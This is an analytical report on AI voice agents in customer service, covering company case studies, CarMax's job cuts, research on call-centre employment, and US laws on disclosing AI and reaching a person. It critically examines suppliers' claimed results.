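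When the phone company brought in its AI, complaints fell more among customers with long experience of the phone menu, and also among older customers. This suggests that bad memories of phone menus are not the main reason people dislike AI, although that is a popular explanation. If people disliked AI mainly because menus had led them to expect any automated voice to waste their time, the customers with the most experience of menus should have reacted worst.

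So bad experiences with menus may make people appreciate the AI more once they have used it, but could still explain their first reaction. The early rise in requests for a person could have come from callers who mistook the AI for another menu until they learned that it could help, or equally from a new system that made more mistakes in its first weeks. Surveys mostly capture the first reaction, because respondents have to imagine the call and many have probably never spoken to a good voice agent.

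The fear of not reaching a person fits the surveys better. In Metrigy's survey, the 59% who would give the AI a chance would do so only if a person is available. This is reasonable, since callers can't know in advance whether the AI will understand their question. Telling callers at the start that an associate is available might therefore keep some from hanging up, although others would ask for the associate immediately. None of the experiments with live calls varied whether callers could reach a person, so the size of this effect is unknown.

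*Customer Service Operations* (2026) reports a survey in which customers preferred a "warm transfer", where the first agent passes on the relevant information before leaving the call, even when it meant a longer wait. This suggests that callers care about more than speed and don't want to start again once they reach a person, though the survey measured stated preferences rather than behavior.

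## What other companies found when AI answered their calls

Companies that have used AI to answer calls mostly report good results, often on a page published by the AI's supplier. The two best-known reversals, at Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the Swedish lender Klarna, were narrower than the headlines suggested. The bank had misjudged how many employees it needed, and Klarna's AI answered written chats, not phone calls. Both companies still rely heavily on AI.

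### Carvana and Cars24

Carvana sells used cars entirely online, and customers can get help from its AI agent, Sebastian. Over two years, inbound calls per sale fell by more than 45%, according to Microsoft's *Carvana builds efficient, seamless customer experience with agent on Azure* (2025). Tacarra Brown, who works on customer experience at Carvana, attributes the drop to improvements in Sebastian. But Microsoft doesn't mention Sebastian answering the phone, so Carvana may have reduced calls by helping customers before they needed to call.

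Calls per sale can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose Carvana used to get 500 calls for every 100 cars it sold. Calls per sale would fall by 45% if it got 275 calls for the same 100 sales, or if it sold 182 cars with the same 500 calls. Lower prices could increase sales that much without any change in customer service. The measure would be even less useful for CarMax, because an agent that answers immediately may encourage more people to call.

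Carvana also built CARE, a system that uses AI to review millions of customer conversations a month. Employees used to check only a sample, which could easily miss a mistake that happens once in a thousand conversations. Microsoft, which supplies the software behind CARE, has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

Cars24, the Indian used-car seller whose AI agents book test drives, lets AI do more of the selling than CarMax does. When a buyer calls, an agent asks about budget, family size and commute, recommends cars from the catalog and can help the caller explore financing. When someone wants to sell a car, an agent takes down the details, schedules an inspection and reschedules it if the seller misses it. If the seller has sold the car elsewhere, the agent asks about the competitor.

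OpenAI, which supplies the models, reports that Cars24's agents handle more than a million minutes of conversation a month. That is about 16,700 hours, or roughly what 100 full-time employees would handle if they spent all their working hours on calls. The figure measures how much Cars24 uses the agents, not how well they work, since calls in which an agent keeps misunderstanding the caller also add minutes.

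OpenAI also reports a 50% increase in the resolution rate for customer support, but doesn't give the starting rate or define the measure. The rate could have risen from 40% to 60%, or from 10% to 15%. The agents also recovered 12% of lost seller leads, people who considered selling to Cars24 and then dropped out. Cars24 used to lose these leads after ten days, so some might have come back if anyone had called them. The advantage of AI may just be that it makes calling all of them cheap enough to be worthwhile.

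OpenAI doesn't say how a caller reaches a person, or how many customers turned up for the test drives the agents booked. Neither supplier reports results from mystery shoppers, who are paid to pose as customers and could check whether an agent described the right car and saved the right appointment.

### eHealth

eHealth, an American health insurance marketplace, published an actual comparison between its AI and its employees. Most of its customers call during the roughly 54 days each fall when people on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, can change plans. The company used to hire and train hundreds of people for the season, and callers could still wait for hours, according to destinationCRM's *eHealth Gives Callers the Regal Treatment*.

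eHealth began looking for an AI system in 2024 and chose one from Regal, a company that sells voice agents. It started a pilot in February 2025 with an agent called Alice, which at first took only after-hours calls. By the end of April, Alice was also taking daytime calls, as Qorus' *eHealth launches AI voice agents to transform health insurance shopping experience* (2025) reports. In November, eHealth (2025) announced that Alice was helping existing customers with questions about bills, insurance cards and applications. Alice then handled all after-hours inquiries about Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, and daytime calls when employees were busy. Vartabedian (2026), in *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent*, reports that eHealth was still using Alice to screen Medicare callers in October 2026.

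Alice isn't licensed to sell insurance, so it collects the caller's details, checks eligibility and reads the required disclosures, then connects the caller to a licensed agent. CarMax's AI agents similarly question callers before a handoff.

In the November announcement, 30.9% of after-hours callers whom Alice assisted expressed interest in buying a plan, compared with 24.4% of those screened by employees, a 27% higher rate. eHealth measured only interest, though destinationCRM calls the result a 27% higher "purchase rate" and says the AI is outselling people. A later figure, for enrollment, is smaller. According to BriefGlance's *Medicare Advantage Shoppers Saved $1,676 Annually in 2026, eHealth Analysis Shows*, a brief summary of company news, Alice raised the likelihood of enrollment by 2.5 percentage points compared with human screeners. If both figures are right, much of the extra interest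 didn't lead to enrollment, or the advantage shrank as Alice took more kinds of calls.

eHealth did the analysis itself and did not say that it assigned callers at random. The result also depends on whom it counted as "assisted". If 21% of Alice's callers hung up too early to count, the share interested among all its callers would be about 24.4%, the same as for the employees. A bias in the other direction is also possible. Callers who waited for an employee were probably keener to buy than those who gave up, which would make the employees' rate look better than it should.

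Even with the same rate as employees, Alice could have increased the number of interested callers by answering everyone. If 100 people call and 20 give up on hold, employees who interest 24.4% of the remaining 80 get about 20 interested callers. An AI agent that answers all 100 and interests the same share gets about 24. CarMax could gain in the same way on busy Saturdays, even if its AI is no more persuasive than an associate.

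The pilot also exposed problems that eHealth then fixed. Alice answered questions efficiently but without enough sympathy, which mattered when someone called to report that a spouse had died. Alice now offers condolences, and the software removes the person who died from eHealth's contact lists. eHealth also shortened its disclaimers and moved them later in the call, because callers were hanging up.

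In Regal's *How eHealth Elevated the Medicare Experience with Always-On Voice AI*, an engineer explains that the AI handles a yes or a no well but can fail when a caller adds details nobody asked for. eHealth also made Alice more predictable by moving decisions, such as whether a caller is eligible for a plan, out of the language model and into ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time. At the busiest times, it switched to "cold" transfers, in which nobody introduces the caller to the licensed agent. The agent still gets a written summary, so the caller may not have to start over.

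Regal and eHealth both report that 77% of callers rated the experience "exceptional", but callers who hung up on Alice were probably less likely to leave a rating. Kumar (2025), eHealth's vice president of product and AI, recommends studying the reasons for low ratings and advises against comparing a voice agent with a company's best employees until the agent is stable. This is sensible during development, but a company that follows his advice may report that its AI outperforms its employees when it has only outperformed the average ones.

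### Florida Prepaid

Florida Prepaid, a college savings program, increased its AI phone agent's share of calls more gradually than most companies have described doing. The agent first took 10% of calls, then 30% within weeks, then 50%. It now answers 75% of calls during business hours and all calls after hours, according to *Florida Prepaid’s Call Center Never Closes Thanks to Agentforce Voice* from Salesforce, which sells the agent.

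Florida Prepaid's agent uses only public information, such as how to enroll and who is eligible, and can't see callers' accounts. If the call is about something sensitive, such as canceling a plan, the agent transfers the caller to an employee and gives the employee a summary. At night, when nobody can take a transfer, it creates a case for employees to follow up on the next day. Before the change, after-hours callers had to call back during business hours, so even a mediocre agent would have been an improvement.

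Like CarMax's 100%, the 75% counts calls that reach the AI first. Salesforce does not report how many of those calls the AI resolved, how many callers asked for a person or how many gave up. But it does report that calls handled by the AI lasted 1.6 minutes on average, compared with 10.9 minutes for calls handled by employees. The AI takes the easy questions and passes on the hard ones, so these averages don't show that it works seven times as fast. A caller who hangs up in frustration after a minute would also lower the AI's average.

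The calls that the agent passed on to employees lasted about two minutes longer on average than employees' calls had before. Salesforce treats this as good news because employees had more time for difficult problems. But removing simple calls would raise the average even if employees handled the rest as before. Suppose an employee takes four simple calls of 3 minutes each and six hard ones of 12 minutes each, for an average of 8.4 minutes. If the AI takes the simple calls, her average rises to 12 minutes, though her total time on the phone falls from 84 minutes to 72. Calls might also run longer because employees have to correct the AI's mistakes, and we can't tell from the average alone which explanation is right.

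Employees read transcripts of the agent's calls and point out what it gets wrong. CarMax's associates could do this too, since they talk to the callers the agent misunderstood or sent to the wrong place.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank's voice bot did much the same job as CarMax's agents. It went live in June 2025 and asked callers what they needed before passing them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said automating simple queries let its teams concentrate on more complex ones. In July, it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs.

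Commonwealth Bank claimed that its bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The employees' union, the Finance Sector Union, disputed this in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal because the bank would not share its call figures.

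In August, the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized. A spokesperson told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. According to the union, managers admitted that they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

By both accounts, the bank's mistake was in its staffing plan. The bank did not say the bot had failed, and did not remove it. The two sides' claims about call numbers could both be true, because the bot could have cut calls by 2,000 a week while other causes added more.

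The claimed reduction of 2,000 calls a week was small for a bank of this size. Microsoft, which has since built a new customer service platform with the bank, says the bank gets 50,000 calls a day. That is at least 250,000 in a five-day week, so the reduction would be less than 1%, and ordinary fluctuations could easily hide it.

The saving also looks too small to justify the cuts. Information Age reports that the bank had about 2,400 contact center employees. If they shared the 250,000 calls equally, each would take about 104 a week, and 2,000 calls would be work for about 19 people instead of 45. This estimate is rough because some employees handle written messages and automated systems handle some calls. A company can avoid the bank's mistake by finding out how many calls still reach employees, and how long they last, before it cuts jobs.

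The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave with a payment. Kathryn Sullivan, an employee of 25 years, chose not to return, ITPro reports. She had helped test the bank's chatbot before losing her job, and said she had inadvertently been training the chatbot that replaced her.

The bank has since expanded its use of AI. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by July 2026, the platform the bank built with Microsoft was handling more than 2 million conversations a month by phone and message. A central program works out what each customer wants and sends simple questions to an AI. Fraud disputes follow a fixed procedure, and customers who seem vulnerable go to an employee, who receives the full context of the conversation.

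Microsoft reports that about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved within that channel. The figure excludes phone calls, so it doesn't measure how well the voice system works. CommBank (2026) says that call center waiting times have fallen by up to 40%, which suggests that 40% was the best result, and it credits its AI tools in general. The bank also says that it tells callers when they are dealing with AI and lets them choose another channel.

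The bank is also spending A$140 million on branches and better connections between its website, phone lines and staff, according to Willing (2026), in *CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support for Complex Customer Service Needs*. Willing also cites a survey, commissioned by the outsourcing company ArvatoConnect, in which 35% of vulnerable customers of financial companies said they could reach a human adviser only after significant effort, and another 15% said they couldn't reach one at all.

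The bank has also kept cutting jobs. The union counts more than 1,000 cuts in 2026, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), while the bank says more than 500 of those affected moved to other roles. Many of the jobs were in technology, so we can learn little about the voice bot from them. The cuts have become a political issue. In November, a parliamentary committee prepared to question the heads of Australia's four largest banks about AI and moving work abroad, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

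### Klarna

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in installments, is often cited as a company that replaced its customer service staff with AI and then regretted it. In its first month, the AI assistant handled 2.3 million written chats, about two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski admitted that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality".

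In his explanation, Siemiatkowski did not specify what was worse. The assistant may have given wrong answers, or customers may have struggled to reach a person. An outside commentator quoted by Customer Experience Dive blamed impersonal conversations and limited access to people. Siemiatkowski's remedy addressed access. He said customers should know that there will "be always a human if you want", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

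Klarna's return to human agents largely changed who did the work that AI didn't. The company began testing a group of remote workers who log in when they want, as Uber drivers do, rather than rehiring its old workforce. Siemiatkowski hoped that they would eventually replace the few thousand agents whom Klarna used through outside companies. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and still not replacing most employees who left. According to heise online's *After AI offensive*, Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to 2,500 by the end of 2025.

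According to Sacra, Klarna said by early 2026 that its assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has described human help as a VIP service. Commonwealth Bank instead gives priority to customers who seem vulnerable. CarMax faces a similar choice of whether to save its associates for callers who are ready to buy or for those the AI can't help.

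In November 2026, Klarna announced another AI assistant, which will help people shop, return goods and book restaurants (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). This suggests that the company's disappointment with AI in customer service did not discourage it from using AI elsewhere.

### Comparing the cases

The table lists the main figure for each company and who reported it.

| Company | AI's task | Share of contacts | Way to reach a person | Reported result | Source of the figure |
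|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvana | Helps buyers and sellers, perhaps not by phone | Not given | Employees take complex cases | Calls per sale down more than 45% | Carvana, through its supplier Microsoft |
| Cars24 | Recommends cars, books test drives and inspections | Not given | Not described | Support resolution rate up 50% | Its supplier OpenAI |
| eHealth | Screens callers, answers service questions | All after-hours Medicare Advantage calls, some daytime calls | Transfer to a licensed agent | 30.9% interested in buying, against 24.4% with employees | eHealth |
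| Florida Prepaid | Answers general questions | 75% in business hours, all after hours | Transfer, or follow-up the next day | 1.6 minutes a call, against 10.9 with employees | Its supplier Salesforce |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Sorted callers | Not given | Transfer to a specialist | 2,000 fewer calls a week, disputed by the union | The bank, through Bloomberg |
| Klarna | Answers written chats | About two-thirds in the first month | Human agents on request | Work of more than 850 agents | Klarna, through Sacra |

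Each company used a different measure, so the table can't show which system works best. The phone systems most like CarMax's are those at eHealth, Florida Prepaid and Commonwealth Bank, where the AI handles simple matters and people take the rest. None of the three companies reports what share of calls the AI resolved on its own or what share of callers hung up on it.

### Why successes and failures are hard to count

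Suppliers choose which customers to write about. If 100 companies installed a voice agent that had no effect, around half would still see an improvement, because sales and call volumes go up and down anyway. A supplier could then fill its website with the best ten, and readers would get the wrong idea of what to expect even if every figure were accurate.

A control group would solve much of this problem. When Florida Prepaid's agent took only 10% of calls, the other 90% could have served as one, provided the phone system picked the agent's calls at random. Regal's platform can compare two versions of an agent on live calls, and eHealth used this feature to test changes. Splitting calls between Alice and employees in a similar way would have produced more convincing evidence than the comparison eHealth published.

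Failures are even harder to count, because a company that quietly ends a pilot has little reason to announce it. The dispute at Commonwealth Bank became public because employees could see the queues and had a union willing to go to a tribunal. Klarna's problems are well known because its chief executive discussed them in an interview. Fortune cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return on investment. The survey covered AI projects in general, but it suggests disappointing results are much more common than the suppliers' pages imply.

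Klarna's admission and the bank's reversal date from 2025, and voice agents have improved a great deal since then. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on the phone, but the bank's forecast of call volume would still have been wrong.

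## CarMax's job cuts and the evidence on call-center work

CarMax has announced about 1,140 job cuts since the summer of 2024. About 350 of them were in its customer experience centers (CECs), whose consultants help customers by phone and online. CarMax made that cut in October 2025, about seven months before the AI voice agents went live. The company cited technology as part of the reason, but the AI it had been describing to investors was Skye, the assistant on its website.

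### Who lost their jobs

Richmond BizSense reported that CarMax let go of about 400 drivers who moved cars around the country in July 2024, after a review of its logistics network showed it needed fewer drivers. The company cut 15 corporate product jobs in August and said it did "not anticipate any further broad reductions" in its workforce.

The CEC cut came 14 months later. In a statement quoted in WTVR's *CarMax cuts hundreds of jobs, 'remains confident' in long-term strategy* (2025), CarMax said it had reviewed the centers and could combine some teams after "several processes and technological improvements". It offered affected employees severance and the chance to apply for other CarMax jobs. According to Virginia Business, 55 of them worked in Virginia.

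In January 2026, CarMax cut about 230 jobs at its headquarters and its finance arm. DealershipGuy reported that most of the affected employees were salaried. In a statement quoted in WTVR's *CarMax announces mass layoffs at Richmond-area corporate offices* (2026), the company said it wanted to reduce costs and have "a faster, leaner corporate workforce", but this time it did not mention technology.

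The latest cut is the only one since the phone agents went live. Zulovich places it in the quarter that ended on August 31, but it appears to have happened on September 18. WTVR's *CarMax cuts about 60 Richmond-area jobs* (2026) is dated that day, a Friday, and IBTimes UK's *CarMax Cuts 145 More Jobs as New CEO Pushes for 'Leaner' Workforce* (2026) reports that CarMax told the employees on a Friday. The 145 people worked at corporate offices in Richmond, Dallas and Atlanta and at Edmunds, the car-information website that CarMax owns. Dallas and Atlanta also have CECs, but both reports describe the jobs as corporate, so there is no sign that CarMax cut phone staff.

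| Date | Jobs cut | Type of job | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2024 | About 415 | About 400 drivers, 15 corporate product staff | Fewer drivers needed, changes at headquarters |
| October 2025 | About 350 | CEC staff | Review of the centers, better processes and technology |
| January 2026 | About 230 | Headquarters and finance arm | Lower costs, leaner corporate workforce |
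| September 2026 | About 145 | Corporate offices and Edmunds | Leaner corporate workforce, according to IBTimes UK |

Announced cuts explain only part of the fall in CarMax's workforce. The company had about 30,000 employees in the summer of 2025 and 27,796 at the end of February 2026, a drop of roughly 2,200. The October and January cuts add up to 580. Rounding and seasonal hiring may explain some of the difference, but CarMax probably also left many jobs unfilled when people quit. It could shrink the CECs the same way without announcing a layoff.

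### Skye and the consultants in 2025

Four months before the CEC cut, CarMax reported large gains from automation. Skye handled 30% more customer interactions without human help than it had a year earlier, according to Digital Commerce 360. Productivity at the customer support centers was up 24%, and customers got faster responses to calls and web chats.

The 30% increase is hard to interpret without knowing how many contacts Skye handled alone before. Suppose customers contact CarMax 1,000 times in a day. If Skye used to handle 100 of those contacts alone, a 30% increase brings that to 130, and the number left for consultants falls from 900 to 870, or about 3%. If Skye used to handle 400, the same increase brings that to 520, and the number left for consultants falls from 600 to 480, or 20%.

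The 24% productivity figure is more relevant to staffing, but CarMax did not define productivity. It could mean contacts handled per hour or cars sold per consultant. Used-car sales rose 9% in that quarter, which would have raised sales per consultant even if nobody worked any differently.

On September 25, according to CarMax's *Q2 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the company reported selling 5.4% fewer cars to the public and promised to cut at least $150 million from its overhead over the next 18 months. Enrique Mayor-Mora, the chief financial officer, said Skye's containment rate and the consultants' productivity had both improved by double-digit percentages over the year. He expected further gains from Skye 2.0, which CarMax had just finished rolling out.

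Rajat Gupta, an analyst at JPMorgan, suspected that much of the saving would come from online and phone support staff, and asked whether this might make it harder to win back lost sales. Mayor-Mora said it would not affect growth. His examples of savings included Skye, which he said would help CarMax "become even more efficient in our call centers", as well as old computer systems, software licenses, manual processes and supplier contracts. CIO Dive reported that CarMax expected AI and other technology to help deliver the $150 million, but much of that technology is unrelated to answering customers.

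CarMax announced the CEC cut about a month later. In December, Mayor-Mora told investors that the company had cut about 30% of the CEC workforce and called the reduction the first significant step toward the $150 million. CarMax said better processes and technology had made associates more efficient and were "empowering our customers to perform more of their shopping activities themselves".

If 350 jobs were 30% of the workforce, the centers had about 1,170 people before the cut and 820 after. This roughly fits the 879 CEC sales associates CarMax counted in February, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs.

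### Efficiency, falling sales and the cost target

Productivity gains and falling sales could explain most of a 30% cut without any AI voice agents. If 100 consultants became 24% more productive, about 81 could do the same work. In the quarter when CarMax made the cut, it sold 8% fewer cars to the public than a year earlier. If the consultants' work also fell by 8%, about 74 would be enough. CarMax kept about 70 of every 100.

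This is only a rough check. CarMax may already have let the centers shrink as productivity rose, which would have left it with fewer people to spare in October. Contacts don't necessarily fall in line with sales either, since people who decide not to buy also ask questions.

Companies also have a reason to emphasize technology when they explain layoffs, because investors would rather hear that customers are serving themselves than that fewer of them are buying. CarMax's claim is more credible than most because it had reported the gains in June, when sales were still growing and it had no layoff to justify. But the gains alone don't explain why it cut jobs in October. By then it had also had a poor quarter and set a public target for savings.

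The CEC cut probably covered only a small part of that target. If each job cost $60,000 a year in pay and benefits (an assumed figure), removing 350 would save $21 million, about a seventh of the $150 million. CarMax reported in April that its overhead, excluding restructuring charges, was 5.4% lower in the quarter to February than a year earlier. It named the CEC cut as one reason, along with smaller bonuses and lower stock-based pay.

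CarMax expected its rate of spending to reflect most of the savings by the end of February 2027. The phone agents went live within that period, so any money they save could count toward the target, but CarMax has not said that they have saved any.

### Did the phone agents cost jobs?

The simplest reading is that AI contributed to the October CEC cut by making CarMax's website better at answering questions, and that the AI voice agents did not contribute. CarMax could have made the cut because it already planned to automate its phone line, but somebody still had to answer the calls until May, and the company's statement referred to improvements it had already made.

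The job cuts may instead have given CarMax a stronger reason to want software that answers calls at once. With 30% fewer people in the CECs, callers may have waited longer. Sales then recovered in 2026, which probably brought more calls to the smaller staff.

The cut also makes it harder to interpret CarMax's claim that its AI voice agents have increased the share of calls it resolves. If the company used the months just before May as its baseline, it compared the agents with call centers that had recently lost almost a third of their staff. The agents could have improved on that baseline without matching the service callers got in early 2025.

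The corporate cuts are even harder to connect with the phone agents. CarMax has given employees Microsoft's AI assistant and AI tools for writing code, so AI may have reduced the need for some office jobs. But phone agents that answer questions about store hours don't replace people in finance or at Edmunds. Reducing costs was also a priority before the agents took their first call. In CarMax's annual report, dated April 15, Barr wrote that the company was "taking decisive action to transform our cost structure".

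### What would show a link

The most useful figure would be the number of CEC associates since May 2026. CarMax publishes it once a year, and the next annual report should appear in April 2027. A fall from 879 would suggest that the agents have reduced the need for consultants, especially if sales keep growing. An unchanged number could also mean that the agents saved labor, because if CarMax sells 10% more cars with the same 879 people, each of them supports 10% more sales. But Skye could also produce that result, so CarMax would have to separate phone calls from online chats.

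The annual figures would probably not show any effect on the service operators, who answer phones at the stores. Medici List's *CARMAX INC* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, gives a single total of 23,888 for store and field employees. If CarMax removed one operator from each of its 256 stores, this total would fall by about 1%, which a normal change in the number of mechanics or drivers could hide.

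Job advertisements are an earlier but weak sign of cuts. Call centers often have high turnover, so CarMax might keep advertising for consultants even as it employs fewer of them. It would be stronger evidence if CarMax stopped advertising for service operators nationwide for several months.

CarMax has better evidence, because it knows how many calls the AI agents pass to associates each week and how long those calls last. If associates' phone hours fell at any stores that got the agents early, but not at the others, that would show that the agents save labor, whether or not CarMax then cuts jobs. Commonwealth Bank had to withdraw its 45 job cuts after misjudging how much work would be left.

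### What associates gain or lose

CarMax says its AI agents free associates for the bigger decisions in car shopping, and that fits the way it pays its consultants. But this is the employer's account of its employees' work, and CarMax has not published a survey of associates or any figures on how they now spend their time.

The same saved hours could also mean fewer jobs. Suppose ten associates take 1,000 calls a week and the AI agents begin resolving 400 of them. CarMax could keep all ten associates and have them spend longer with each remaining caller, or it could keep six. The choice probably depends on sales. When there are more customers to serve, as in the summer of 2026, the extra time is valuable. In a slump like that of 2025, with a savings target to meet, managers would find it much easier to justify keeping six.

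Associates could say which of these is happening, but they have said little publicly. MotorBiscuit's *CarMax cuts hundreds of customer service jobs across the country* relays a local television report in which several people who lost CEC jobs in 2025 described how they found out, which for some was in a short video call. These accounts are secondhand and concern how CarMax handled the layoff. They don't describe the job as it is now, because the people who gave them left before the phone agents arrived.

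### Customer-service employment beyond CarMax

The best evidence on whether AI is reducing this kind of work across the economy comes from payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records covering millions of American workers from ADP, a payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment changes within the same firms, so that a bad year for one company would not look like an effect of AI.

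After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to those in less exposed occupations. Customer service and software development were the paper's two main examples. Employment fell among the youngest customer service workers, while it held steady or grew among more experienced workers in exposed occupations.

Their August 2026 paper, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The figure compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that one in five lost a job. For example, the gap would be 19% if employment fell from 100 to 89 in the exposed group and rose from 100 to 110 among their peers. Such a gap can also arise without layoffs if employers hire fewer beginners. The figure covers many occupations, so the loss in call centers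 could be larger or smaller.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on either in any of the occupations. However, the data end in 2024, and the study covered chatbots that employees used in their own work. An AI voice agent that answers the phone instead of an employee could have a larger effect.

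The evidence is stronger that AI raises the productivity of people who stay in these jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI tool to different agents at different times. The tool suggested replies during written chats. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners gained the most, while the most experienced agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

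That 15% is more reliable than CarMax's 24%, because the researchers could compare agents who had the tool with agents who didn't yet. A company might need fewer people even when AI only assists them, because at 15% higher productivity, 87 agents can do the work of 100. Whether the company keeps the other 13 depends on how many customers call.

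## US law on AI that answers customer calls

As of December 2026, no federal law specifically requires a company to tell inbound callers that they have reached an AI, or to connect them to a person. Maine and Utah require disclosure in some circumstances. From January 1, 2027, California will require large companies to tell callers when they are talking to an AI they could mistake for a human, and to offer to connect them to a person. Callers may also have a claim if an outside supplier records them without their consent or if the AI misinforms them, but the loss will often be too small to be worth suing over.

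### Must the company say that the voice is an AI?

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in general. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), the Act requires a company to disclose a chatbot only if customers wouldn't expect one and knowing about it would likely affect what they choose or do. A caller who asks when a store closes will probably do the same thing whether a person or an AI answers. The case for disclosure is stronger if a caller describes her debts because she believes a person is listening.

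In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone service, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Congress wrote that act to stop unwanted robocalls, and it restricts making calls with an artificial or recorded voice without the consent of the person called. The ruling therefore doesn't apply to calls that customers place to CarMax. It would matter if CarMax's agents began phoning customers, for example to remind them of a test drive.

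State laws differ mainly in what triggers the duty to disclose.

| Law | When the company must disclose the AI | Covers phone calls? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | A reasonable consumer might take it for a human | Yes | Yes |
| Utah | The customer clearly asks | Yes | Yes |
| New Jersey | A bot sells or advertises merchandise or real estate | Unclear | Yes |
| California's bot law | The company means to mislead people about the bot's identity, to deceive them and encourage a sale | No | Yes |
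| California's AB 1609 | A reasonable person is likely to take it for a human | Yes | No, starts January 1, 2027 |

Maine's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) explicitly includes "aural" conversations. Whether a company must tell callers they are speaking with AI depends on how human the agent seems. An agent that sounds natural and says "um" probably requires notice, but a stiff voice that nobody could mistake for a person does not. According to DLA Piper, someone suing under this law doesn't have to prove that the agent actually misled anyone.

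In Utah, a customer has to make a "clear and unambiguous request" before a company must disclose that its agent is AI, according to Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). "Am I talking to a real person?" would count, but "you sound odd" probably wouldn't. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500. A company avoids this fine if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout. The law may lapse in July 2027, when Utah's AI act is set to expire, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

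California's older law forbids using a bot to mislead people "online". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account, which doesn't fit a phone agent. New Jersey's law may have a similar limit, depending on whether "bot" includes software that talks on the phone.

California closed the gap with AB 1609, which the governor signed on September 28, 2026. The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including CarMax. They may not present their AI as human, and they must clearly disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

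Several states have also passed stricter laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Some require a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to an AI. Many of these laws exempt customer service, according to Wiley Rein's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*.

A company that takes calls from every state could avoid most of these complications by opening each call with a sentence such as "I'm an AI assistant." It may lose some callers, as the experiments on disclosure suggest, but it would no longer have to judge how human its agent sounds.

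### May the caller insist on a person?

Callers in most of the country have no general right to reach a person, but AB 1609 will create one for customers in California. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) requires a large business to let customers ask for a person in ordinary ways, such as by saying so, during its regular business hours. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment to speak to someone within one business day. After a person picks up, the business must also try to keep any further hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

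Suppose a customer in Sacramento asks to speak to a person at 2:00 on a Tuesday, when every associate is busy. If nobody will be free by 2:15, CarMax could offer to call him back at 11:00 on Wednesday, but it couldn't just tell him to try again later. The AI agent could still ask which car he is calling about, but it couldn't keep asking questions until he gives up.

The law is less strict than the 15-minute limit suggests. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable" methods designed to comply, and it isn't liable for delays caused by emergencies or outages. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who waits 40 minutes can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. These sums are trivial for CarMax unless courts count each mishandled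 call as a separate violation. In that case, 1,000 mishandled calls could cost the company almost $10 million.

It is also unclear whether first-time callers have this right. The law defines a customer as someone living in California, and determines residence by the address on their account. Many people who phone about a used car have no account. Other definitions in the law mention prospective customers, so legislators probably meant to include them, but a company could argue otherwise. The duty to disclose the AI is clearer, because it depends on what a "reasonable person" would believe.

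"Regular business hours" are the hours when a company customarily maintains customer service. Although CarMax's AI agents answer around the clock, the phrase most likely refers to staffed hours, since the law gives a ten-hour day, five days a week, as an example. CarMax's *Reach a car-buying expert* lists its phone line as open from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., Monday to Saturday, so a caller at midnight probably couldn't insist on a person.

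The Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest in preserving call-center jobs, sponsored the bill. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who wrote it, said it would free customers from long holds and "frustrating AI chatbot loops". CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed the bill along with other business groups and warned that it would raise costs and could make service worse. Service could get worse if companies moved employees from difficult problems to simple questions to meet the time limit. The appointment option makes that less likely, because a company can spread the calls over the next day.

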